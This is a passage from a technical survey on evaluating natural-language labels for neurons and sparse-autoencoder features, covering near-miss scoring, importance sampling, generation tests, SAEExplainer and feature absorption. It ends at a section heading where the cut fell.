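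On random negatives, bypass raised the average AUROC for GPT-2, all three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, whichever model wrote the labels. On harder negatives, gains of 0.08 to 0.22 remained when Qwen wrote the labels. When Mistral wrote them, only Pythia-1.4B kept its gain of almost 0.08, while the differences for the other four models fell to between −0.01 and 0.03. Testing only on random negatives would have made this benefit of bypass look more reliable than the full results support.

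A near-miss score also doesn't estimate precision in the corpus. Suppose a second feature activates in 900 of the 1,000 contexts containing "stop". The label "the word stop" then has a precision of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the first feature. Yet if the 20 negatives all came from the remaining 100 contexts, the label would again have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The test shows that the label covers some text where the feature is inactive, but it doesn't measure how common that text is.

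Near-miss scores are still useful for comparing several labels for the same unit if every label is tested on the same passages. Searches that start from the label easily break this condition because they give each label its own negatives. Pooling the negatives and testing every label on the whole pool avoids this.

### Sampling unevenly and reweighting

To estimate precision in the corpus, an evaluator can still look for near misses, but must weight each passage by the number of corpus passages it represents. Recording activations for the whole corpus takes little effort. Judging whether each passage fits the label takes much more, so the aim is to judge the passages where a judgement is most informative.

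In the "stop" example, suppose a rough search flags 2,000 of the inactive contexts as similar to the label, including all 800 with the word "stop". A researcher randomly samples 50 contexts from each of three groups: active, inactive and flagged, and inactive and not flagged. Each sampled context's weight is the size of its group divided by 50. The table gives the expected result for "the word stop".

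| Group | Contexts in corpus | Contexts judged | Weight | Judged to fit | Estimated number that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 200 | 50 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| **Inactive, flagged** | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| **Inactive, not flagged** | 97,800 | 50 | 1,956 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 200/(200 + 800) = 0.2, which is correct. Without the weights it would be 50/70, or about 0.71. A uniform sample of 150 contexts would contain, on average, only 1.5 with "stop" and 0.3 on which the feature is active, so it would usually give no useful estimate.

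This procedure is a simple case of *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing passage x uniformly from the corpus, q(x) the probability of drawing it under the uneven scheme, and h(x) the quantity to average. Then

Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

because q(x) cancels. The left side is the average over the corpus. The right side is the average under uneven sampling when each passage has the weight p(x)/q(x). In the example, p(x) is 1/100,000 for every context. A third of the sample comes from the 2,000 flagged contexts, so q(x) is 1/6,000 for each of them and the weight is 0.06. Multiplying by 100,000/150 turns this into the number of corpus contexts that each judged context represents, which is 40, as in the table.

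The equation holds only if every passage that contributes to the average has some chance of selection. This rules out using only the passages that most strongly activate neighboring features, because weaker ones would never be selected. Edited passages do not work either, since they have no known frequency in the corpus. A researcher can still use neighboring features by flagging every inactive context that activates one of them, then sampling at random from the flagged contexts.

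The choice of q(x) determines how noisy the estimate is. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use a standard theorem that the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to |h(x)|p(x). If h(x) is never negative, this choice makes the weighted value h(x)p(x)/q(x) the same for every passage that can be drawn, so even one draw would give the exact average. In practice, h(x) depends on judgements that nobody has made yet, so researchers have to approximate it with something easier to obtain.

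Large weights also magnify mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepted one of the 50 unflagged contexts in the example, the estimated number of false positives would rise by 1,956 and the estimated precision would fall to about 0.07. Human raters make such mistakes often enough that a practical method has to deal with them.

### A crowdsourced study of vision neurons

Oikarinen's *Beyond Top Activations* applies importance sampling to human evaluation of neurons in image models. It estimates how well a neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the concept its label names across the whole dataset, not just among the images that activate it most. Having people label all 50,000 images for one neuron and explanation would cost about $600.

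To choose which images to show, Oikarinen uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text. An image is more likely to be selected if the product of its standardized activation and standardized SigLIP estimate is far from zero. The sampling rule is

q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x)

The second term gives every image a chance of being selected, even when SigLIP misses the concept. It also keeps q(x) at or above 0.2p(x), so the weight p(x)/q(x) cannot exceed 5.

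Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images and selected the images they thought contained the concept. Oikarinen estimates their error rate at about 23%. A majority vote of three independent raters would still be wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in 1% of images, that error rate would produce far more false detections than real ones.

The study therefore uses Bayes' rule to turn the ratings into a probability that the concept is present. With a prior probability of 5% and an error rate of 23%, two positive ratings out of three give a probability of only 0.15, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as definitely present. Even three positive ratings give 0.66. The prior can also come from SigLIP, in which case it varies from image to image.

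Oikarinen reports that guided sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and that the Bayesian method reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lowered the cost about 40-fold. The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with labels from five explanation methods. For each of the 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, three raters judged each of 180 images. This cost $2,160, or $2.16 per pair, compared with about $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority voting.

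The estimates were still fairly rough. In a validation test on ten ResNet-50 neurons, the expected error at this budget was about 20% of the true correlation with the SigLIP prior and 25% when every image had the same prior. The benefit of guided sampling also depended on how well SigLIP recognized the concept. In a simulation with 180 images and no rating errors, guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it detected little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either guided or uniform sampling.

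The best explanation method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods based on large language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen attributes this partly to their focus on strongly activating images, which made their explanations too specific. Sampling across the whole dataset can therefore reveal labels that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

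The same approach should work for text, with a small language model or an embedding search in place of SigLIP. A fully automatic evaluation is also possible, since using SigLIP alone gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's. But using one model to both choose and judge the passages is risky, because if it fails to recognize a near miss, it will rarely select that passage and will probably misjudge it when it does.

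## Testing an explanation by generating text that fits it

To estimate a label's precision from a corpus, a researcher has to find texts that fit the label, and these may be rare. In the worked example, only 1,000 of the 100,000 contexts contain "stop", and many labels describe something much less common. A generation test avoids this search by having a language model write the texts.

### The procedure

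1. Give a language model, the *generator*, the label and nothing else about the unit.
2. Ask for several varied texts that fit the label.
3. Run each text through the model that contains the unit, and record the unit's activation on every token.
4. Take the highest activation in each text.
5. Compare it with a threshold or with the activations on control texts.
6. Report the share of generated texts that activate the unit.

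The generator should receive only the label because any other information could make up for what the label leaves out. If it also received passages that activate the "stop" feature, it would probably write more sentences with "don't stop", and the label "the word stop" would pass the test despite omitting "don't". Tian and colleagues generate text from activating examples, but to test the feature, not a label.

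The wording of the prompt affects which parts of a label the texts cover. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asks for ten sentences of 15 to 30 words that vary in context and subject and test different aspects of the label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) asks for five literal examples and tells the generator that it need not include every group the label mentions. With the second prompt, a half-right label could pass because the generator wrote only about the correct half.

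Researchers usually take the highest activation in a text because a feature may activate on a single token, such as "stop", and stay at zero on the rest. But a longer text is more likely to contain an unrelated activation. If each token had a 0.1% chance of one, a 20-token text would contain at least one about 2% of the time, and a 200-token text about 18%. Generated texts and controls should therefore be similar in length.

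The threshold can be zero, which counts even very weak activations, or some fraction of the unit's highest known activation. He and colleagues require more than 50% of the highest activation that Neuronpedia has stored for the feature. This excludes weak activations, but it also excludes texts on which the feature activates normally at moderate strength. The stored maximum can also be far too low. For one feature it was 2.97, which gave a threshold of about 1.5, but one generated sentence reached 12.44, which would have given a threshold of about 6.2.

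Control texts show how active the unit is on text that does not fit the label. They matter most for neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero. But controls unrelated to the label cannot show where the unit stops activating. EleutherAI considered having a model write texts that almost contain the concept instead, but found that models are not good at this.

The table shows how four groups made these choices. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels for neurons in image models, so it generates images instead of text.

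| | Generated for each label | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EleutherAI** | 10 texts | none | number of texts that activate the feature |
| **He and colleagues** | 10 sentences | none | share of sentences above half the stored maximum |
| **Gur-Arieh and colleagues** | 5 sentences | 5 unrelated generated sentences | pass if the first five have the higher average |
| **Kopf and colleagues** | 50 images | real images from a standard dataset | two measures of how far the activations differ |

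### Why broad labels fail and narrow ones pass

Every text in a generation test is supposed to fit the label, so each one is either a true positive or a false positive. The share that activates the unit therefore estimates precision. The test contains no texts outside the label, so it has no false negatives and cannot estimate recall.

Given the label "stop after don't", the generator writes ten sentences containing "don't stop". The feature activates on all ten, even though the label leaves out the 80 contexts with "won't stop". Given the label "the word stop", the generator might write about bus stops, stop signs and people who stop for lunch. If its sentences resemble those in the corpus, about two in ten will contain "don't stop" or "won't stop" and activate the feature.

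The table shows the expected result of a generation test alongside the detection scores with random negatives, assuming that the generated texts resemble the corpus texts that fit each label.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection, balanced accuracy | Generated texts that activate, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"stop after don't or won't"** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| **"the word stop"** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.996 | 2 |
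| **"stop after don't"** | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 |
| **A quotation of one activating context** | 1 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 10 |
| **"any text"** | 0.002 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The generation test easily reveals the flaw in the label "the word stop", which detection almost entirely missed. But it gives the same perfect score to the correct label, a label with a recall of 0.6, and a label that covers only one context.

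But generated text may not resemble the corpus. Let d be the share of the generated "stop" sentences that contain "don't stop" or "won't stop". The expected score of the label "the word stop" is then d, whatever its precision in the corpus. A language model asked for short sentences with "stop" may well produce "Please don't stop" often. If half of its sentences are like this, half will activate the feature, and the label will look two and a half times as precise as it is in the corpus. As with edited passages, importance weights cannot easily correct this.

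Even without this bias, ten texts give only a rough estimate. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a share p of n texts is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For two activations in ten texts, p is 0.2 and n is 10, so the interval for the label's precision is (0.392 ± 0.314)/1.384, or about 6% to 51%. For ten activations in ten texts, it is 72% to 100%. Ten texts are enough to tell a very imprecise label from a perfect one, but not to measure the precision of either very accurately. With 10 activations in 50 texts, the same 20% rate as in the first example, the interval narrows to between 11% and 33%.

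### Tests on SAE features and vision neurons

EleutherAI ran a generation test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 SAE features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the generated sentences did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the generator may have written poor examples, or that the explanation may have left out context the feature needs, as the explanation "the word stop" does. The test did not distinguish between these causes, so a failure alone does not show that an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI also suggested that generation scores might help find context-dependent features whose explanations are too broad.

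Kopf and colleagues have checked the method most thoroughly. Their framework, CoSy, puts the label into a prompt for a text-to-image model and generates 50 images. It then runs these images and a set of control images through the network and compares the neuron's activations on the two sets. The control images come from the validation set of the network's training dataset, such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of mostly everyday objects and animals.

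CoSy reports two scores. One is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image. The other is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the controls. A broad label lowers both. Suppose a neuron activates only on flying birds, its label is "birds", and one generated image in five shows a bird in flight. If the images of flying birds all activate the neuron more than the controls do, and the other generated images behave like controls, the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

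Kopf and colleagues first tested CoSy on 50 output neurons in each of four image models. The correct label of an output neuron is known because it is the class the neuron detects. Correct labels had average AUROCs of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real images of the same class did, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. These results are good evidence that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, but not that it can distinguish a correct label from a narrow one.

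Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods of writing labels, on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. Average AUROCs were between 0.73 and 0.96 for INVERT, between 0.78 and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and between 0.44 and 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT may have done well partly because it chooses labels by maximizing AUROC, though on real images. MILAN often produced abstract labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into an image. Its low scores therefore reflect the limits of the image generator as well as the quality of its labels. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable to people anyway. That is reasonable, but people may easily understand a label like "white areas" that an image generator handles poorly.

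### Training a model to pass the test

A generation test is automatic, so researchers can also use it as a reward in training. He et al. trained language models to write labels directly from an SAE feature's direction, without seeing any text that activates the feature. They first fine-tuned the models on labels from Neuronpedia. Then, for each of several thousand further features, the model wrote six candidate labels, and a generator wrote four short texts for each candidate. Each candidate's reward was the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.

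The preferred label in each training pair was the candidate with the highest reward. The rejected label was normally the best candidate whose reward was at least 15% lower. He et al. trained the model to favor the preferred labels, then repeated the process once with new candidates written by the improved model.

On held-out features, the resulting labels did better in the generation test than Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote. The table shows the average percentage of generated sentences that activated the feature above half its stored maximum, for 300 features in each layer.

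| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B, 20** | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| **Gemma-2-9B, 31** | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, 15** | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, 25** | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| **Gemma-2-27B, 10** | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| **Gemma-2-27B, 22** | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

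The default labels failed on about two thirds of the sentences or more. Since the threshold is strict, these figures probably understate how often the features were active at all. The comparison between methods is fairer, because the same threshold applies to every label in a row. But it favors SAEExplainer, which He and colleagues trained on a very similar test. They used different prompts for training and evaluation to limit this advantage.

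Neuronpedia labels one Gemma-2-9B feature "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written to fit this label, about adding a button to an HTML template, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label for the same feature includes the programming language Dart, a file from the app toolkit Flutter, and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A sentence written to fit that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the stored maximum of 80.6.

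Neuronpedia's label is too broad, since it covers much text unrelated to Dart. But the sentence that activated the feature contains the Flutter file name and all three other terms, and any one of them might have been enough. The activation does not show that the whole combination is necessary, or that the feature stays inactive on Dart code that contains none of them.

The second example is a Llama-3.1-8B feature that GPT-5 labeled "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence about an analyst who checks, signs and sends a report did not activate it. SAEExplainer labeled the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, against a stored maximum of 2.97. He and colleagues describe GPT-5's label as a spurious concept. The label could also be very broad, since "hates" is itself a third-person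 singular verb ending in "-s".

SAEExplainer's label could be too narrow. If the feature activated on "Hates" in any title, or in any sentence, the film titles would still activate it. Checking this would require an ordinary sentence such as "She hates Mondays", which the generation test would not include because it doesn't fit the label.

The reward has the same gap. Suppose the candidate labels for the "stop" feature include "stop after don't" and "stop after don't or won't". Both will produce strong activations, so removing "won't" from a label doesn't lower the reward. The reward does penalize "the word stop", but less than the share of activating texts would, because only one of four texts has to activate the feature. If each text has a 20% chance of activating it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

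Labels became more specific during training. One began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences generated from it activated the feature. After two rounds, the label described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all of the sentences generated from it activated the feature. Much of this change must be an improvement, but a perfect score cannot show whether the feature also activates on American ships.

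He and colleagues report that when they raised the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then ten, the generation score rose, but the labels became worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. They suggest that choosing the candidate with the highest activation narrows a label's meaning. That explanation is plausible, but the result is indirect evidence of lower recall, because a label can describe what activates a feature while giving little information about its effects.

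A human test gives some evidence against severe narrowing. Three people read a label and two similar texts, only one of which strongly activated the feature, and chose the text they expected to activate it. They were right for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would average 25. The labels seem to cover the strongest activations fairly well, but the test did not include weaker ones, which might include those on "won't stop".

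### The "input-based" test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a label by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. They call this test *input-based* because it concerns the inputs that activate a feature, in contrast to a second test of how the feature affects the output. All the text is generated, though readers could easily mistake the test for real-text scoring.

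This test is lenient towards broad labels as well as narrow ones. The prompt specifies neutral sentences that are "completely unrelated" to the label, so an SAE feature will usually have zero activation on all five. The label then passes if at least one of the other five sentences activates the feature. "The word stop" has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing. A label with a precision of 0.5 would pass 97% of the time.

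He and colleagues ran the same input-based test alongside their own stricter one, and the scoring rule made a large difference. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default labels passed the input-based test for 63% of features, but only 21% of the sentences in the stricter test exceeded the threshold.

Long labels may have an advantage too. The prompt tells the generator to include words from the label, and only one token in a sentence has to activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this is one reason longer, more informative descriptions did better on the input-based test than on their output test. A label that lists several possible triggers could pass even if only one is right.

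The pass rates for neurons and SAE features are also hard to compare. Labels written from the most strongly activating text passed for 86% of neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, but for 56% of SAE features from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1 8B. A neuron normally has some nonzero activation on any sentence, so one of the two averages will almost always be higher, and an unrelated label should pass about half the time. A rarely active SAE feature would usually have two averages of zero, so an unrelated label would fail. The neurons' pass rate is therefore weaker evidence of good labels than it appears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave.

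### Why generated test sets miss coverage

A generation test usually does not measure recall, even with corpus text added as controls. The corpus includes contexts that activate the unit, and a narrow label should lose points for those it leaves out. But a generated test set normally records a text as fitting the label only if the generator wrote it from that label, so all the corpus texts count as negatives, including those that fit the label.

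Suppose a researcher tests the explanation "stop after don't or won't" with ten generated sentences and uses the whole corpus of 100,000 contexts as controls. The feature activates on the ten sentences and on 200 of the contexts. All 200 fit the explanation, but they count as false negatives because they are controls, so the measured recall is 10/210, or about 0.05, when the true recall is 1.

For "stop after don't", 120 of the 200 contexts fit the label and the other 80 are genuine false negatives. All 200 count as false negatives in the test set, so the apparent recall is again 10/210. In a random sample of 1,000 controls, about two would activate the feature, and both labels would have an apparent recall of about 10/12, or 0.83. Apparent recall therefore depends on the number of controls and not on the label's coverage.

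Oikarinen and colleagues describe such test sets as inherently "missing labels". They conclude that evaluations based on generated inputs are biased towards labels that are too specific and should not be used alone. Missing labels hardly affect some scores, but using those scores does not recover the information about coverage.

CoSy's AUROC is one of these scores. Kopf and colleagues repeated their check on output neurons after removing images of the correct class from the controls, and the average AUROCs for correct labels stayed the same to two decimal places. With 1,000 equally common classes, images of the correct class make up only 0.1% of the controls, so including them can lower the AUROC by at most 0.001.

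For the same reason, the AUROC falls little when a narrow label omits images that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron activates equally on ten of the 1,000 classes, but its label names only one. The label's recall is 0.1, but the nine missing classes are only 0.9% of the controls. If the generated images activated the neuron more than all the other controls did, the AUROC would be at least 0.99.

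The remedy is to judge whether each control text fits the label. That part of the evaluation then becomes real-text scoring, and near misses are just as hard to find. Huang and colleagues combine the two methods in this way, using generated text for one half of an audit that measures both error rates.

### When the generated text is at fault

A generation test also gives a misleading result if the generated texts are too similar. Ten versions of "Please don't stop the music" would all activate the "stop" feature, but they amount to little more than one test. If the results of any two texts have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the effective number of independent texts is

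n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten texts with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective sample size of 1.8, so the 95% interval should be much wider than the one for ten independent texts. Asking for varied texts, removing near duplicates, or combining texts from several prompts helps.

A prompt that makes generated images more realistic can also make them less varied. For CoSy, Kopf and colleagues measured both properties using the cosine similarity between image embeddings. With their main image model, the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the concept, produced the images most similar to real ImageNet photographs, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.71 for "photo of". But the close-up images were also more similar to one another, at 0.89 compared with 0.84. Kopf and colleagues used the close-up prompt for ImageNet, although the gain in realism was very small compared with the loss of variety.

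Short generated texts can also lack context that occurs naturally in a corpus. A feature might activate on a player's name only in the middle of a match report, or on a bracket only inside a long piece of code. In their evaluation prompt, He and colleagues ask for natural, grammatical English sentences of at most 30 words, which is a poor fit for one of their own labels, "LaTeX document class and package declarations". The test of Neuronpedia's coding label may have had the same problem, since the test sentence described HTML instead of being HTML. Generating the kind of document the label describes, at a realistic length, would be a fairer test.

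Some features activate on inputs that ordinary sentences don't reproduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 SAE features in Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning they had never activated on its corpus. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences from labels based on the feature's effect on the output, and built another 1,450 sequences from the tokens behind those labels. They activated 576 features. The written sentences activated only 12% of these, while a start-of-text marker followed by a single token activated 73%. Such short inputs are not typical text, so activating a feature with them is little evidence of whether its label is useful. But the results show that a feature can remain inactive across 150 sentences and still respond to a token related to its label.

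Labels about spelling are hard to test for a different reason. Language models process text as tokens, which often span several letters, so a generator may make mistakes when writing sentences for a label such as "words whose third letter is r". If the feature then stays inactive, the label may still be correct, because the sentences may not fit it. Small differences in form can matter too. One of SAEExplainer's labels describes the word "Further," with a capital letter and a comma, as in "Further, we show". A generator that wrote "further" in the middle of a sentence would be testing a different token.

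For most labels about spelling or punctuation, a short program can check whether each generated text fits by searching for the required characters. The program can also put suitable dictionary words into ordinary sentences, so that the test doesn't depend on the generator's spelling. For other labels, a person or a second language model can reject texts that don't fit, as long as they can't see the activations. If they could, they might reject the texts that show the label is too broad.

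## Telling a bad label from an unreliable feature

Suppose a language model writes ten texts to fit an SAE feature's label, "harmful requests", and the feature activates on only six. The label may be too broad if, for example, the feature responds only to requests about weapons. Or the feature may respond to every kind of harmful request but miss some in no recognizable pattern. The label's measured precision is 0.6 in both cases, but a narrower label fixes only the first problem. In the second case, the feature will keep missing requests under any label, and a researcher who studies it will learn only how the model handles the requests that activate it.

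Tian and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is specific to SAE features. A neuron is part of the model, so if a neuron and its label don't match, the label is wrong. An SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model, so a mismatch can come from a bad label, a bad approximation, or both.

Sometimes the label is plainly at fault. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts written from the label didn't activate the feature well, presumably because most of them were about clothing, but the label still scored highly on real text.

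In other cases, reading the misses shows that the feature is more reliable than it looked. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature for "board" induction, in which a word that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again, making "board" a likely next word. An automatic check found texts with this pattern on which the feature stayed inactive. The check had defined the concept too broadly, since in general "board" was clearly not the right next word in these texts, often because the context pointed more strongly to a different repetition.

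### Generating from examples instead of a label

Tian and colleagues distinguish a bad label from an unreliable feature by testing the feature without its label. They run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, plus five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each passage consists of the activating token and up to ten tokens on either side. They give GPT-4.1-mini the 15 passages with the activating tokens marked, and prompt it to write ten new ones that keep whatever the examples share and vary only what differs among them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

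This is roughly the precision an ideal label would have. Tian and colleagues describe the method as a test with a perfect explanation, precise enough to produce texts that people can't tell from the originals "but nothing broader". For the "stop" feature, the examples would include "don't stop" and "won't stop", and the generator would write more of both. The feature would activate on nearly all of them, which would show that the earlier result of two out of ten came from the label "the word stop", not from an unreliable feature.

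The generator could copy the activating examples, so Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that two passages share. A generated passage and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two activating examples. Two generated passages did so slightly more often, at 4.3%, so the ten test passages are a little less varied than ten natural passages would be.

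### Interpretable features that miss similar text

The main results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and part of Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope collection. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061 after filtering. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity scores are noisy because each is based on ten texts, so some of the 82 features are probably more sensitive than their scores suggest. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance does not explain the 23.

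Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with interpretability and −0.06 with activation frequency. The weak correlation with interpretability makes sense because SAEBench's random windows rarely resemble the activating passages. Noise in the interpretability score also weakens the correlation. When Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, most seemed interpretable.

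A low sensitivity score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check for this, Tian and colleagues took features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 and asked blinded annotators to rate how closely a new text matched several passages that activated the feature. The new text was a generated text that had failed to activate the feature (62 cases), another real activating passage (24) or a text generated for a different feature (16).

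The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related", so they were not just approving everything.

The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the 83% runs from about 64% to 93%. One of the annotators was also an author. Still, poor imitation can't explain most of the failures.

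Even if an annotator finds the misses indistinguishable from the hits, the feature may not be unreliable. An annotator who reads a few short passages may overlook a condition that the feature depends on, as the automatic check did for the "board" feature. The misses would then follow an unnoticed rule, and the feature would be reliable on a narrower concept. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem because its synthetic data have 16,384 known features, but for a real language model, someone has to look for the rule.

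### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A second feature activates on "short" instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the information that the word begins with S.

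To confirm this, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set individual features to zero. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

SAE training encourages absorption because it rewards sparsity. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features, with a total activation of 2. It can instead learn one feature with the direction (s + t)/√2 and activate it at √2, or about 1.41. Both options reproduce s + t exactly, but training favors the second because it uses fewer active features and less total activation.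 The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off for "short".

The same thing happened in a toy experiment with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE's version of the common feature did not activate when the rarer one was present.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that activates on 95% of words beginning with S and misses the rest. Changing the label can't fix this very well. "Words that begin with S, except short" would be accurate, but the list of exceptions may be long and arbitrary. A test with ten texts could easily fail to reveal the misses, because even with a fair sample of S-words, the probability that all ten activate the feature is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

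### Width, sparsity and the cut-off

Wider SAEs have lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, the average fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that all the SAEs had the same distribution of activation frequencies. They also found the decline in all seven SAE designs from SAEBench. Among SAEs of the same width, those that allowed more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

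Absorption would produce both patterns, since *A is for Absorption* finds more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to cope better with increasing width, did best on their absorption test and did not generally get worse as they got wider. Yet Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs fell with width, as it did for the other SAEs. Either something else lowers sensitivity, or the absorption test, which covers only first letters, misses much of the absorption.

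*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* proposes a different cause. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each input, so a feature close to the cut-off can drop out after a small change in wording. In one case with k = 128, paraphrasing the sentence moved a feature from 128th to 155th. Across GPT-2 SAEs, 94% of the activations nearest the cut-off disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

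In the paraphrase study, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, whereas doubling or quadrupling the number of features hardly mattered. This conflicts with the results of Tian and colleagues, but the methods differ enough that both findings could be right. Tian and colleagues generate text mostly from the strongest activations, which are presumably far from any cut-off. The paraphrase study includes weak activations, and it averages all the token vectors in a text before applying the SAE, which researchers don't normally do. Its GPT-2 SAEs are also much smaller, with at most 12,288 features. The study acknowledges that paraphrasing is also an imperfect test of reliability, because some features track wording or grammar and should switch off when the wording changes.

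Changing the training objective to penalize features for losing their place after a paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rarer GPT-2 features from 0.467 to 0.555 on held-out text, but made almost no difference for Gemma-2-9B. The GPT-2 gain is evidence that some misses come from the SAE, because the experiment used no labels.

### Limits of the example-based test

Tian and colleagues excluded most of the features they sampled. A feature had to activate at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, which removed the rarest ones. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its own passages after they were cut to about 21 tokens. This second filter is reasonable because a feature that needs a paragraph of context would fail on short generated texts even if it were reliable. But it removed 51% of the features in the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the widest, so the comparison across widths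 is between groups that were selected differently. The decline did persist when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cut-off. The 6% figure applies only to common features that need little context.

Most of the examples are top activations, so the score mainly measures the strong end of a feature's range. If the "stop" feature's strongest passages all contained "don't", the generator would write few sentences with "won't", and the feature could get a perfect score even if it missed half of all sentences with "won't". Drawing examples evenly from the whole range would make the test harder.

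The generated texts also tend to put the word meant to activate the feature too early. In about 30% of them, five or fewer tokens came before it, and texts with short openings failed more often. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues say short openings may be the reason for three of them. Asking for a full sentence before the activating word would be an easy improvement.

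In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the prompt alongside the examples, and the generated texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general, which led the generator to stray from what the examples had in common. They give no figures, but the finding suggests that broad labels are common enough to make features look worse than they are. A low score on a label-based generation test is therefore, by itself, weak evidence against a feature.

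### Running both tests on the same feature

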